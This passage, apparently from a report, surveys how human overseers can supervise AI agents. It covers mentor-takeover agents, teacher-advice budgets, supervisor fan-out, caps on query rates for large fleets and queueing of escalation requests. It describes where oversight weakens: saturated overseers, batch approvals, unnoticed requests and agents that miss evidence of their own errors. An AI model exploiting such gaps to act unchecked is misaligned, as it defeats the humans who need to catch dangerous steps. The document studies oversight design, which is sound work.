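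*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, but which believes they could drop to −L, where L is a large number chosen by the designer. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random, for stretches of increasing length, so that the agent can learn from them.

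Over T steps, mentors control the agent for on the order of T^(2/3) × log T steps in random stretches. They also take over for safety, but the expected total of these takeovers stays below a fixed limit however long the run lasts. The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions. Within a run, the chance that a random stretch begins falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million. The omitted constants still matter. If the agent values each step's reward at 90% of the one before, a stretch that begins around step one million lasts 23 steps, so mentors still control the agent about a fifth of the time.

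Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent, when acting for itself, will never be the first to cause an event that a short enough computer program can recognise, such as the deletion of a backup. The agent doesn't need to know which events are bad. The designer has to double L for each extra bit in that program's length. The agent avoids new good events along with new bad ones, so it could not be the first to reach a result beyond all its mentors.

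No computer can run this agent exactly, so any real version would use a trained model's predictions instead of ideal ones. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) gives a condition under which the approximate agent is certain to make the same decision about deferring. The ideal agent's expected value must differ from the threshold by more than (L + 1) × b + ζ, where b limits the error in the model's predictions and ζ the error in its planning. Suppose b is 1%, planning is perfect and the threshold is −1. If L is 99, the margin is 1, so the two agents are certain to agree when the ideal agent's expected value is above 0 or below −2. If L is 199, the margin is 2. The expected value can't exceed 1, so the approximate agent is never guaranteed to act alone when the ideal one would. A designer who raises L for safety therefore needs a more accurate model, or the agent may ask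 for help it doesn't need.

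## Spending a fixed budget of teacher advice

The mentors in the last section answer every question, and the theory only requires the questions to become rarer. Research on action advising instead fixes the amount of advice in advance. A student agent learns a task by trial and error, and a teacher who already knows the task can, up to B times, tell it which action to take. The student takes the advised action and learns from the reward, just as it would after an action it chose itself.

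Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, posed the problem of how a teacher should spend a fixed budget of advice. Their teacher was a program, and they hoped that such programs would one day teach people to play computer games. They limited the advice mainly because human students have limited patience and attention. Later researchers kept the budget but often had in mind a person teaching a machine, and a count of messages leaves out much of a human teacher's work.

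### Four rules for when to speak

Torrey and Taylor proposed four rules. Under early advising, the teacher gives advice in the first B situations, when the student knows least.

Under importance advising, the teacher saves its advice for situations where the choice matters. The teacher has learned a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, which estimates the total reward from taking that action and then following the teacher's own policy. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and worst values:

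I(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a).

I(s) is the gap in expected score between the best and worst moves in state s. In an empty corridor in Pac-Man, every move leads to about the same score, so I(s) is small. When a ghost is one step away, I(s) is large. The teacher gives advice only if I(s) reaches a threshold t. The advice is worth at most I(s), and it is worth that much only if the student would otherwise choose the worst move.

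In mistake correcting, the student announces its next action, and the teacher gives advice only if the state is important and the action is wrong. In predictive advising, the teacher instead guesses the next action using a model trained on the student's past actions. Torrey and Taylor treated mistake correcting as an upper bound because students can't always announce their actions, but a coding agent does so whenever it shows a permission prompt.

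Suppose an engineer may give a new agent ten pieces of advice during its first 100 decisions. Every fifth decision is serious, and a wrong choice wastes 60 minutes. The rest are routine, with only 2 minutes wasted by a wrong choice. Without advice, the agent gets every second decision of each kind wrong. The threshold is 30 minutes.

| Rule | Where the ten pieces go | Mistakes prevented | Minutes saved | Decisions the engineer looks at |
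|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early advising | Decisions 1 to 10 | 1 serious, 4 routine | 68 | 10 |
| Importance advising | The first ten serious decisions | 5 serious | 300 | 50 |
| Mistake correcting | The ten serious mistakes | 10 serious | 600 | 100 |

The table assumes that the agent learns nothing, which understates the value of early advising. If one answer about a serious decision taught the agent to get all later serious decisions right, each rule would save about 600 minutes, and early advising would need the engineer for only ten decisions. The best rule therefore depends on how quickly the agent learns from an answer.

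### What happened in Pac-Man

In Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man experiments, a teacher could give 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of moves in one good game, to a student that practised for 1,000 games. The weaker students saw the game through 16 simple measurements and could learn to score about 2,600 points, while the stronger ones used 7 carefully designed measurements and could reach about 3,800. Early advising helped the weaker students, who had a simpler policy to learn, a lot, but it made no significant difference to the stronger ones. Mistake correcting beat importance advising for both, and it worked best for the stronger students when the teacher spread its advice over 100 games.

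Predictive advising depended on how well the teacher predicted the student's moves. It matched mistake correcting in one comparison, but it fell slightly below importance advising where the teacher predicted only 61% of the moves. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the teacher could give 100 pieces of advice, and all the gains were smaller because no single move wins or loses. The researchers tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best, which favors every rule that has a threshold.

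*Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) treats the teacher's job as a separate decision problem. At each step until the budget runs out, the teacher chooses whether to give advice, based on its own action values, the remaining budget and what it can observe of the student. A program can then learn when to give advice, so nobody has to tune a threshold for each student.

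Their method, Q-Teaching, rewards the teacher only when it gives advice. The reward is the value of the advised action minus the value of either the student's own choice or the worst available action. The table shows the worst-action version, which did slightly better. Scores are averages over 1,000 practice games.

| Rule | Student announces its move | Weaker student | Stronger student | Games until the stronger student's advice ran out |
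|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | | 1,485 | 3,080 | |
| Early advising | No | 1,910 | 3,113 | 2 |
| Importance advising | No | 2,027 | 3,162 | 30 |
| Q-Teaching | No | 2,048 | 3,116 | 12 |
| Q-Teaching | Yes | 2,103 | 3,235 | 13 |
| Mistake correcting | Yes | 2,086 | 3,430 | 240 |

For the stronger student, the rules without announcements gained at most 82 points over no advice, which wasn't statistically significant. Mistake correcting gained 350 points, but the teacher had to follow the student for 240 games to use as many messages as early advising used in two.

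Fachantidis and colleagues also found that the best player isn't the best teacher. In a separate test, six teachers each gave advice on every fourth move until they had given 1,000 pieces. The teacher that scored worst when playing alone (2,493, against 3,634 for the best player) improved every student it taught and helped almost as much as the most helpful teacher. Among 30 teachers trained in the same way, those with steadier scores tended to have better students, although the correlation was weak (−0.3).

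The likely reason is that an action's value is calculated as if the teacher will also make the next moves. If an engineer tells an agent to start a three-step database migration and the agent then improvises the second step, it might have been better not to start. A teacher who advises only occasionally therefore has to recommend actions that are good whatever the student does next.

### Letting the student ask

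*Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared three rules for when the student should ask for advice. The student can ask when its action values are close together, when a state is unlike any it has seen, or when its action values are far apart. The third is the importance rule applied to the student's own estimates. The first and third rules respond in opposite ways to the gap between action values. A small gap may mean that the student is unsure which action is best, but it also appears in the empty corridor, where any move will do.

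In *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019) let agents both ask for and give advice. Three agents had to cover three landmarks on a 10 × 10 grid, and each had separate budgets for asking and answering. Each agent had a neural network with fixed random weights and trained a second network to copy the first one's outputs on the states the agent had learned from. A high copying error meant that a state was unfamiliar. An agent asked for advice when its error was high, and another agent answered only if its own error was low.

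The gains were modest with budgets from 1,000 messages to unlimited. When the agents had different amounts of experience, the best setting improved their learning curve by about 2%. When each had trained on a different layout, early advising with 5,000 messages improved it by 7% and raised the final score from 0.86 to 0.89, but importance advising gave almost no significant advantage. Raising the budget above 10,000 messages made no difference for these agents, because they had stopped needing help.

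A student that asks only about unfamiliar states has a problem if the teacher arrives late. Practising alone has already made the states familiar, so the student won't ask for help even where it has learned bad habits. Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, fixed this by training the copying network only on states where the student had received advice, so a state counts as new until the teacher has given advice on it.

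The researchers tested this in a small maze, with a teacher who arrived a quarter of the way through 100,000 steps. The students that asked when they were uncertain or when a state was new ignored the teacher and kept performing poorly, while the advice-novelty student caught up. Raising the budget from 5,000 to 50,000 messages made the early-advising student do much worse, because it spent too little time acting on its own choices.

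The experiments also used five simplified Atari games, with 1.5 million steps of practice in each. With a budget of 50,000 messages, advice novelty gave final scores that averaged 20% above those from early advising. Random asking scored 6% above early advising, and no advice scored 35% below it. With 250,000 messages, advice novelty was 17% above early advising and random asking was 16% above, so choosing when to ask by novelty gained little over asking at random.

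These budgets only make sense when the teacher is a program. At six minutes per answer, the company's three engineers would need 208 working days to answer 50,000 messages. In *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020) proposed making a budget last longer by having the student repeat an earlier answer when a situation recurs, partly because trying an advised action once may teach it little in a noisy task.

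### Watching and speaking

A budget of B messages counts only the times the teacher gives advice. Under importance advising or mistake correcting, the teacher has to watch everything the student does to decide when to advise. With predictive advising, the student doesn't have to announce its intended actions, but the teacher still watches every move. Ilhan and colleagues call constant monitoring impractical, and *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists it as part of mistake correcting.

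The teacher's total effort is better written as

effort = w × S + a × N,

where S is the number of decisions the teacher looks at, w the time each look takes, N the number of messages and a the time to write one. The budget caps N and leaves S free. Suppose each look takes the engineer two minutes, each piece of advice another six, and the 20 serious decisions are now spread over 1,000 decisions instead of 100. Mistake correcting still uses ten messages and still saves ten hours. It now takes the engineer 2 × 1,000 + 6 × 10 = 2,060 minutes, or about 34 hours.

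Amir and colleagues measured S, the number of states the teacher had to assess, in Pac-Man with students that had already practised for 100 games. Students taught by mistake correcting (limited to important states) scored highest, reaching 3,056 after 200 further games, compared with 2,688 under the next-best rule. But mistake correcting required the teacher to assess 72,382 states, while the most demanding student-initiated rule required 6,359. At one second per state, mistake correcting would take the teacher about 20 hours, and the student-initiated rule less than two.

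One defence of the original budget is that a program can watch without using anyone's attention. This holds for all the experiments so far, but it doesn't help an engineer whose teacher is a person. People also can't keep watching well for long, as the paid testers showed when they missed more planted commands the longer they worked.

If the student decides when to ask, the teacher can skip most of the watching, but the advice is timed worse. The student's estimates are poor when it most needs help and, like the agent that misread a tilde, it won't ask about a mistake it doesn't suspect.

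Amir and colleagues therefore tried a joint scheme. The student asks for attention when it thinks a state is important, and the teacher looks and decides whether to give advice. After giving advice, the teacher keeps watching until the student no longer needs it, which also avoids switching back and forth. Students learned as well as they did under mistake correcting, but the teacher still looked at 64,711 states, a saving of only 11%, because these novices asked for attention about half the time. When the students had practised for 300 games beforehand, the saving grew to about 92,000 states.

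The joint scheme also lasted longer, 140 games instead of 90 (one passage in the paper gives 50 for the latter, but 90 fits the gap it reports). The extra length matters little to a person in a self-driving car, who is there anyway and cares about how often they have to look up. It matters more to an expert who comes into a laboratory to train a robot and has to stay until the training is done.

The joint scheme worked because the student missed few important states, although it raised many false alarms. In the example with 1,000 decisions, suppose the agent flags 100, including all its serious mistakes. The engineer spends 200 minutes looking at them and 60 advising, and saves 600. If the 100 flags miss half of the serious mistakes, the engineer spends 230 minutes and saves 300. A false alarm wastes two minutes, while a missed mistake wastes an hour. The other two student rules rarely picked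 out important states, so joint schemes that used them for the first step did worse than asking at random.

Amir and colleagues expect the importance rule to do badly in tasks where nearly every mistake is reversible, such as mapping new territory, and they suggest asking about uncertain or unfamiliar states there. Where some actions are plainly dangerous, designers can decide in advance what is important. For example, a rule that an agent must get approval before deleting a table is importance advising with the threshold built into the software. Nobody has to watch for the moment when advice is needed, but the rule covers only dangers that the designer thought of.

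### Triggers that need no watcher

Some newer systems ask for help when software detects a particular event. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025) describes SPARQ, a method designed for robots that asks only when learning has stalled. The robot tracks a measure of its progress, such as its average reward. It asks if this measure has dropped by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps, as long as some budget remains and a waiting period has passed since the last question.

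Muraleedharan and Anamika tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube, over 50,000 steps. The arm succeeded 61% of the time when it never asked for help, and every time when it always asked, asked at random, or used SPARQ. Always asking used 26.6% of the allowed budget, SPARQ used 13.2%, and asking at random used 12.6%. They attribute how well random asking did to the simplicity of the task, where help is useful at almost any time. They argue that SPARQ's steadier pace would tire people less, but they didn't test this on people. A stall in progress also shows only that something is wrong, not which decision to ask about, and an agent that seems to be progressing well can still be about to wipe a database.

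In *When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a small language model attempts tasks on websites, and when it fails one, the system considers asking a teacher, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, to demonstrate it. The system first checks GPT-4o's record on similar tasks and skips the request if GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than about a third of them, unless the record is too small to judge by. This check matters because the teacher often can't help. In one run, GPT-4o could solve only 40 of the 111 tasks that the small model had failed.

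The system needed 45 requests to collect 20 usable demonstrations from those failures, while choosing at random needed about 57. Across two sets of tasks and two training methods, the full system made 22.6% fewer requests than asking after every failure. Zhang and colleagues call the success rates comparable, though out of 125 or 150 tasks, the small model solved three more in one comparison and two to four fewer in the other three. Waiting for failure is suitable for web forms in a test environment, but not for actions that can't be undone.

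A more ambitious approach applies the value-of-information rule to each request for advice. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) built an agent that asks a language model only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds the price of asking, and that checks the reply again before acting on it. They tested it on two tasks in a simulated grid world, with 60 episodes and at most 60 requests in each.

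On the first task, with the smaller of two advisers, the agent scored 0.093 when it never asked for advice, 0.056 when it always asked (about 3,400 requests), and 0.122 when it followed the new rule (75 requests). Always asking lowered the score because the adviser's bad suggestions overrode the agent as it was improving. On the second task, the rule gave no significant benefit, but the agent still made 59 requests.

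Shihab and colleagues then gave other agents the same number of requests, placed at random or all at the start of an episode. Their rule beat random placement in one of four comparisons and the early schedule in none. Its benefit came from asking rarely, and they found no evidence that it chose better moments to ask than a simple schedule did.

This seems to contradict the Pac-Man results, where timing mattered a great deal. The difference may be who chooses when advice is given. Torrey and Taylor's teacher knew the game and could recognize critical moments, while SPARQ and the agent in Shihab and colleagues' study had to judge from their own partial knowledge. Zhang and colleagues' system, which did beat random choice, relied on the teacher's record instead of the student's uncertainty. If that is right, a company would do better to have its engineers write rules once about which decisions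 matter than to rely on a new agent to judge when it needs help.

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) uses a different kind of budget. It trains agents with a penalty for each question beyond B, where B is the minimum number the task requires plus zero, one, two or four extra. Questions within the budget carry no penalty, so the agent has no incentive to ask fewer than B. Setting B this way also requires knowing the minimum, which nobody does outside a designed benchmark.

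If the budget counts messages, a one-word reply also uses as much of it as an hour's explanation. *Learning to Ask* (2026) has a small model consult a larger one and takes the length of the reply into account. It trains a separate model to write the questions, and rewards that model when the question makes sense on its own, the reply stays under a set length and the advice leads to a right answer. When engineers give the advice, the nearest equivalent is a budget in minutes, with agents that learn to ask questions narrow enough to answer in that time.

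## How many agents one person can serve

A limit on each agent's questions doesn't tell the company how many agents an engineer can look after. Roboticists call that number fan-out. They calculate it from the interaction time (IT) and from the neglect time (NT), which is how long an agent can work acceptably without attention. If the agents are alike and work independently,

FO = NT / IT + 1.

Suppose an agent works for 40 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of an engineer's time. While it works, the engineer can give 2 minutes each to 20 other agents, so the fan-out is 40 / 2 + 1 = 21.

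How long an agent can be left alone depends partly on how much loss of performance its designer accepts. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as the time before an agent's expected performance drops below a chosen threshold. In the study, 40 students guided simulated robots through mazes while other tasks kept them away from each robot for set periods. After 30 seconds alone, robots that followed a list of waypoints still worked at about 40% of capacity, while robots that took one instruction at a time or were steered by joystick had dropped to about zero. A designer who accepts 30% of capacity can therefore leave the waypoint robots alone for longer, and give each person more of them, than one who insists on 60%.

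Crandall and colleagues tested whether such measurements predict how a team will do by taking them from 13 people and then having 24 others manage three robots each. The predicted completion times were mostly close to the actual ones, but in complex mazes with less capable robots, people finished much faster than predicted. They had stationed the robots in different areas and ignored any robot with no target nearby. The formula doesn't allow for this because it assumes that each robot has its own job.

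### Why measured fan-out is lower

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) gave each person 18 simulated robots to search a dark maze for ten targets, and counted how many robots were moving at any moment. Eight people raced one another for prizes, because earlier participants who were paid a flat fee had not tried hard.

| Type of robot | Fan-out in a cluttered maze | Fan-out in a more open maze |
|---|---|---|
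| Stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Much of the interaction time passes in the person's head, so Olsen and Wood estimated it by dividing the time a robot stayed active after each command by the measured fan-out. Since all the robots had the same controls, the estimate should have been the same for each type. In the cluttered maze it was, at about 3. But when they varied the robots' speed, it rose from 2.5 for people who kept fewer than two robots moving to 3.5 for people who kept more than four. Olsen and Wood attribute the increase to the extra effort of monitoring more robots and switching between them.

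With agents that work 40 minutes, the engineer's fan-out drops from 21 to 14 if each additional agent adds five seconds of monitoring and switching to every visit.

People also step in before they have to. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by timing robots until they got stuck, which consistently overestimated how long people would leave them alone. Users redirected robots that were heading for a dead end and gave short errands to robots they didn't trust. To account for this, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues built a new model in *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) that splits neglect time into the time a robot can work by itself and the time the person believes it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and the achieved fan-out falls further below that limit as the two times diverge. In their study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out. A follow-up,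 *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), confirmed the new model's advantage in a different test environment.

In the company's case, an engineer who checks on every agent after 10 minutes has a fan-out of about 10 / 2 + 1 = 6, even if the agents could safely work for 40 minutes. A better agent won't raise that number until the engineer trusts it enough to check less often.

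Agents also lose time waiting for the person. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the waiting time WT to the formula:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

In one experiment, 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Drones waited 35 seconds on average in the queue when several needed help at once, and 264 seconds when the person hadn't noticed that they needed help. Including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software assisted. The drop was 36% with software that armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the person objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but unnoticed problems were the largest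 source of delay in both easy and hard sessions.

More assistance didn't always help. One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes, and people became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they missed drones in trouble. If the agents in the 40-minute example wait an average of three minutes for the engineer, the fan-out is 40 / (2 + 3) + 1 = 9.

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) tested four ways of predicting fan-out against people's actual performance. Twelve people collected objects from a maze with two, four, six or eight robots, and lost any robot still inside after eight minutes. They did best with four to six robots. With six or eight, they collected only about three more objects than with two, though from deeper in the maze, and they lost more robots.

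None of the four methods predicted this consistently. The basic formula gave higher estimates when people had more robots during the measurement, because people with only two robots micromanaged them, which made neglect time look short. The version with waiting time gave steady estimates that were too low. A company should measure its engineers' fan-out with about as many agents as it plans to run, since a trial with two agents per engineer will give a misleading estimate.

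### The ceiling on query rates

Fan-out describes one person, and the staff-time budget described earlier does the same job for a whole staff. With n agents, q requests per agent-hour, t hours per request and m overseers, it becomes

n × q × t ≤ m × u.

Here u is the overseers' utilisation, the permitted share of their time. Five overseers at 80% utilisation who take 3 minutes per request can answer 5 × 0.8 / 0.05 = 80 requests an hour. With 100 agents, each can make 0.8 requests an hour. With 10,000, each can make one every 125 hours, or about one in five days of non-stop work.

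At 100% utilisation, the ceiling for one engineer is 21 agents, the same as in the fan-out formula, because each agent needs 2 minutes out of every 42. At 80% it is 16. Even 80% may be too high, since Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, the five overseers answer 70 requests an hour. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that concern safety researchers.

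### Longer runs and larger fleets

Plaut and colleagues showed with their catastrophe model that the longer a single agent runs, the less risk each step may carry. Suppose N agents each take T steps a year and ask about only a few of them. If the company accepts at most a chance R of serious harm in that year, the risk per unasked step can average no more than about R / (NT). Doubling either the number of agents or the number of steps each takes therefore halves the permitted risk per step.

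The same growth reduces the share of steps that people can check. Five overseers who together answer 80 requests an hour for 2,000 hours a year give 160,000 answers. The table assumes that each agent takes 100,000 steps a year and that the company accepts a 1% chance of harm.

| Fleet | Steps a year | Share the overseers can check | Permitted risk per unasked step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agents | 10 million | 1.6% | 1 in 1 billion |
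| 10,000 agents | 1 billion | 0.016% | 1 in 100 billion |
| 10,000 agents, ten times faster | 10 billion | 0.0016% | 1 in 1 trillion |

If a run is longer only because it lasts more years, the overseers also have more time, so they can check the same share of steps. The permitted risk per step still falls if the company wants to keep the run's total risk the same.

An agent that asks more readily lowers the risk but takes more of the overseers' time. It can reduce both only by getting better at telling dangerous steps from safe ones. Suppose 10,000 of the billion steps are dangerous. If the agents choose 160,000 steps to ask about at random, they will ask about one or two of the dangerous ones. If they can pick out 160,000 steps that include all 10,000 dangerous ones, they will ask about every dangerous step, even though 15 out of every 16 questions turn out to be unnecessary.

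Even if agents judge well when to ask, overseers who are right 94% of the time would still approve about 600 of the 10,000 dangerous steps, which is too many for a 1% target. The company also has to reduce the number of dangerous steps, for example by taking away the agents' permission to delete backups.

### How much good judgement is worth

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human review different agents need to reach the same reliability. The agents audited hospital records, answering questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave one of four verdicts and stated its confidence as a percentage. A person would review every verdict below a confidence threshold. The researchers chose each agent's threshold on 375 cases and tested it on another 375. The agent and its reviewers together had to be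 right at least 76% of the time, with 95% statistical confidence.

Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases used to set the threshold, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person and Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less help because its stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet 5 had been more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, where chance would be 50%. If each review took three minutes, five overseers who spent 80% of an eight-hour day on reviews could support about 2,160 audits by Sonnet 5 or 1,630 by GPT-5.4.

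Across the 16 systems they tested, accuracy and this ability to sort answers were almost unrelated, so a company can't infer one from the other. Comparing systems at a single reliability target is also noisy. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate, and Qwen sorted its answers better, but Qwen sent 61.9% of cases to review and MiniMax sent 33.9%. Qwen sent more because its confidence scores came in steps, and the nearest usable threshold made it far more reliable than the target required. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values and had to send every case to a person.

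Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time instead of having people review the cases, so no combination of agent and reviewer could do better than 90%. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person. The savings were large only because the target was barely above what the agents managed alone, so they are weak evidence of what to expect from a fleet that can make at most one error in a billion steps.

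Agents might have room to improve, because their records often contain evidence of their mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The errors typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run, long before they became apparent. An agent that asked for help whenever its records conflicted might catch many of these errors early. But the study covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often successful runs contain similar conflicts, which would lead the agent to ask unnecessary questions.

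### Ways to raise the ceiling

The company could hire more overseers. It would need 500, or one for every 20 agents, to let 10,000 agents ask 0.8 times an hour. That may be worth the cost if each agent does enough valuable work, so the ceiling depends partly on money. But the number of overseers has to grow as fast as the number of requests.

Two people also don't necessarily handle twice as many agents as one. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 48 people, alone or in pairs, use robots to search simulated buildings for bombs, with or without mines outside. People in pairs each controlled over 35% fewer robots than people working alone. Without mines, they controlled 2.2 robots each instead of 3.5. They also found 3.6 bombs each instead of 5, though that difference could be chance. The researchers think two people didn't have enough work, since there were only six robots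 and five buildings.

Adding mines and eight more robots gave pairs more to do. The pairs reported less mental strain than people working alone and answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander. A second overseer may therefore help most by adding spare attention, since unnoticed problems caused the longest waits in the drone experiment.

Agents could also share answers. If nine out of ten requests repeat a question that another agent has already asked, each of the 10,000 agents can have an answer every 12.5 hours instead of every 125. Sharing works well for conventions, such as which of two database layouts the company prefers, but helps little with questions like whether anyone still needs a particular folder. But a single wrong answer can mislead every agent that reuses it. Agents also have to recognise which cases are alike, which again takes good judgement about when to ask.

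Batching requests about the same project saves time because the engineer has to understand the situation only once. Suppose that takes two of the three minutes and deciding takes one. Ten requests would take 12 minutes together instead of 30, so the staff could answer 2.5 times as many. The gain can't exceed three times, however large the batch, because each request still needs a minute to decide. Some agents also have to wait while a batch fills.

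If the engineer skips that minute and approves the whole batch at once, the gain is larger but the oversight is weaker. Three experiments in Perkins (2025), *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, included schemes in which people commanded agents in groups. Group commands were necessary for very large teams, but people were less able to see what individual agents were doing and to redirect them.

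### Whether better agents need less help

The ceiling would matter less if agents needed less help as they improved, and the fall in interventions among Anthropic's staff suggests that agents do. But people may also give better agents harder work, which could require more help. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, more than 70% of users in May 2026 asked its coding agent, Codex, to do something that would take a person over an hour. Virtualization Review's *Codex study points to work's agentic AI future with some surprises* (2026) adds that about a quarter of sampled individual users had requested a task of more than eight hours. OpenAI used a model to estimate these durations, and its sample included only users who let it train on their requests.

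Agents ask more questions on harder tasks, as Claude Code did. If a fleet's interventions fell by 39%, as they did at Anthropic, but harder work doubled them, they would end up about 20% higher than before. This comparison is rough because the 39% counts people stepping in, while the doubling counts the agent asking.

The staff's workload depends on requests per hour, though, and harder tasks also take longer. If an agent spends four times as long on a task and asks twice as many questions, it asks half as often. The company could then run twice as many agents if each answer took no longer than before. But answers may well take longer, because an engineer has more to read before answering a question about eight hours of work than a question about one hour.

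### How long agents run unattended

Anthropic measured the length of a turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted by the user. In early 2026 the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes three months before, though these long turns later became somewhat shorter. An agent that works for 40 minutes is therefore unusual. If each stop takes 2 minutes of the user's time, a 45-second turn gives a fan-out of 1.4 and a 45-minute turn gives 23.5. Many turns end because the work is finished, but the user still has to read the result and think of something else for the agent to do.

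Experienced users also supervise differently. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users did so in over 40% after 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to replace approvals with watching, and a count of the agent's requests doesn't include the time they spend watching.

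*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) gives more recent and more extreme figures for OpenAI's own staff. Only 10.7% of them run a single agent at a time, and 28.6% regularly oversee five or more. On 11 June 2026 the median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours, and those of the top 1% ran for at least 71 hours, the equivalent of about nine agents working through an eight-hour day. *Agentic AI turns work into delegation* reports from the same study that about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran agents at the same time, so OpenAI's staff are unusual.

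Nine agents is close to the most that the Microsoft developers interviewed for ParallelPilot had usually run. Kathy Kam describes 50 agents per engineer at Amazon. If each answer takes six minutes and the engineer spends 80% of the day answering, each of the 50 agents has to work for more than six hours between questions. If Kam's agents can't do that, some of them must be waiting for an answer or working without one.

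## Sharing a pool of overseers among many requests

Even if the budget includes more staff time than the requests need, some agents will have to wait, because requests sometimes arrive while every overseer is busy. Queueing theory predicts the wait from the number of requests per hour, the time each one takes and the number of overseers.

### How long a request waits

Suppose ten overseers share one queue and take 3 minutes per request on average. Let λ be the number of requests per hour, t the interaction time in hours and m the number of overseers. The load a = λt is the average number of overseers who are busy, and the utilisation is u = a/m. The mean wait is

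W = P × t / (m − a),

where P is the chance that a new request finds everyone busy. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang derived P for calls that arrive independently of one another:

P = X / (X + Σ aᵏ/k!), with X = (aᵐ/m!) × m/(m − a),

where the sum runs from k = 0 to m − 1. This is the Erlang C formula, which Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, applies to the requests that agents escalate to people. With 160 requests an hour, the load is 8 and P is 41%, so the mean wait is 0.41 × 3 / (10 − 8), or about 0.6 minutes.

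| Requests an hour | Utilisation | Chance of having to wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80% | 41% | 0.6 minutes |
| 180 | 90% | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 190 | 95% | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 198 | 99% | 96% | 29 minutes |

At 200 requests an hour the queue grows without limit. The wait stays short when overseers are idle for a fifth of the day, so a manager who fills that time by giving them more agents would make the wait longer.

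### One pool or several

Splitting the ten overseers into groups makes agents wait longer, even if each group gets its fair share of the 160 requests. With two groups of five, the mean wait rises from 0.6 to 1.7 minutes. With five pairs it is 5.3 minutes, and with a separate queue for each overseer it is 12 minutes. Each overseer is still busy 80% of the time, but now one can sit idle while a colleague has requests waiting.

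A large pool can also run closer to full capacity. At 95% utilisation, requests wait about 0.3 minutes with a hundred overseers, compared with 5 minutes with ten. The number of requests in progress varies by roughly the square root of its average, so ten times the load needs only about three times the spare staff.

In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023) found similar savings for remote truck drivers in the Netherlands. Trucks joined a single queue and drivers took them in order of arrival. Since trucks stand still while people load them, 0.6 drivers per truck were enough to avoid any delay, and 0.4 were enough if small delays were acceptable. The simulation left out everything a driver does besides driving.

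Organisations sometimes give up the advantage of a shared pool on purpose. According to *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024), social media platforms commonly assign posts to individual reviewers at random, so that each has a similar mental workload. This gives every reviewer a separate queue.

Pooling also loses its advantage if overseers take longer on requests from unfamiliar projects. If that adds 30 seconds to each request, the mean wait for the pool of ten rises to 4 minutes, more than twice the wait for two groups of five who know their own projects.

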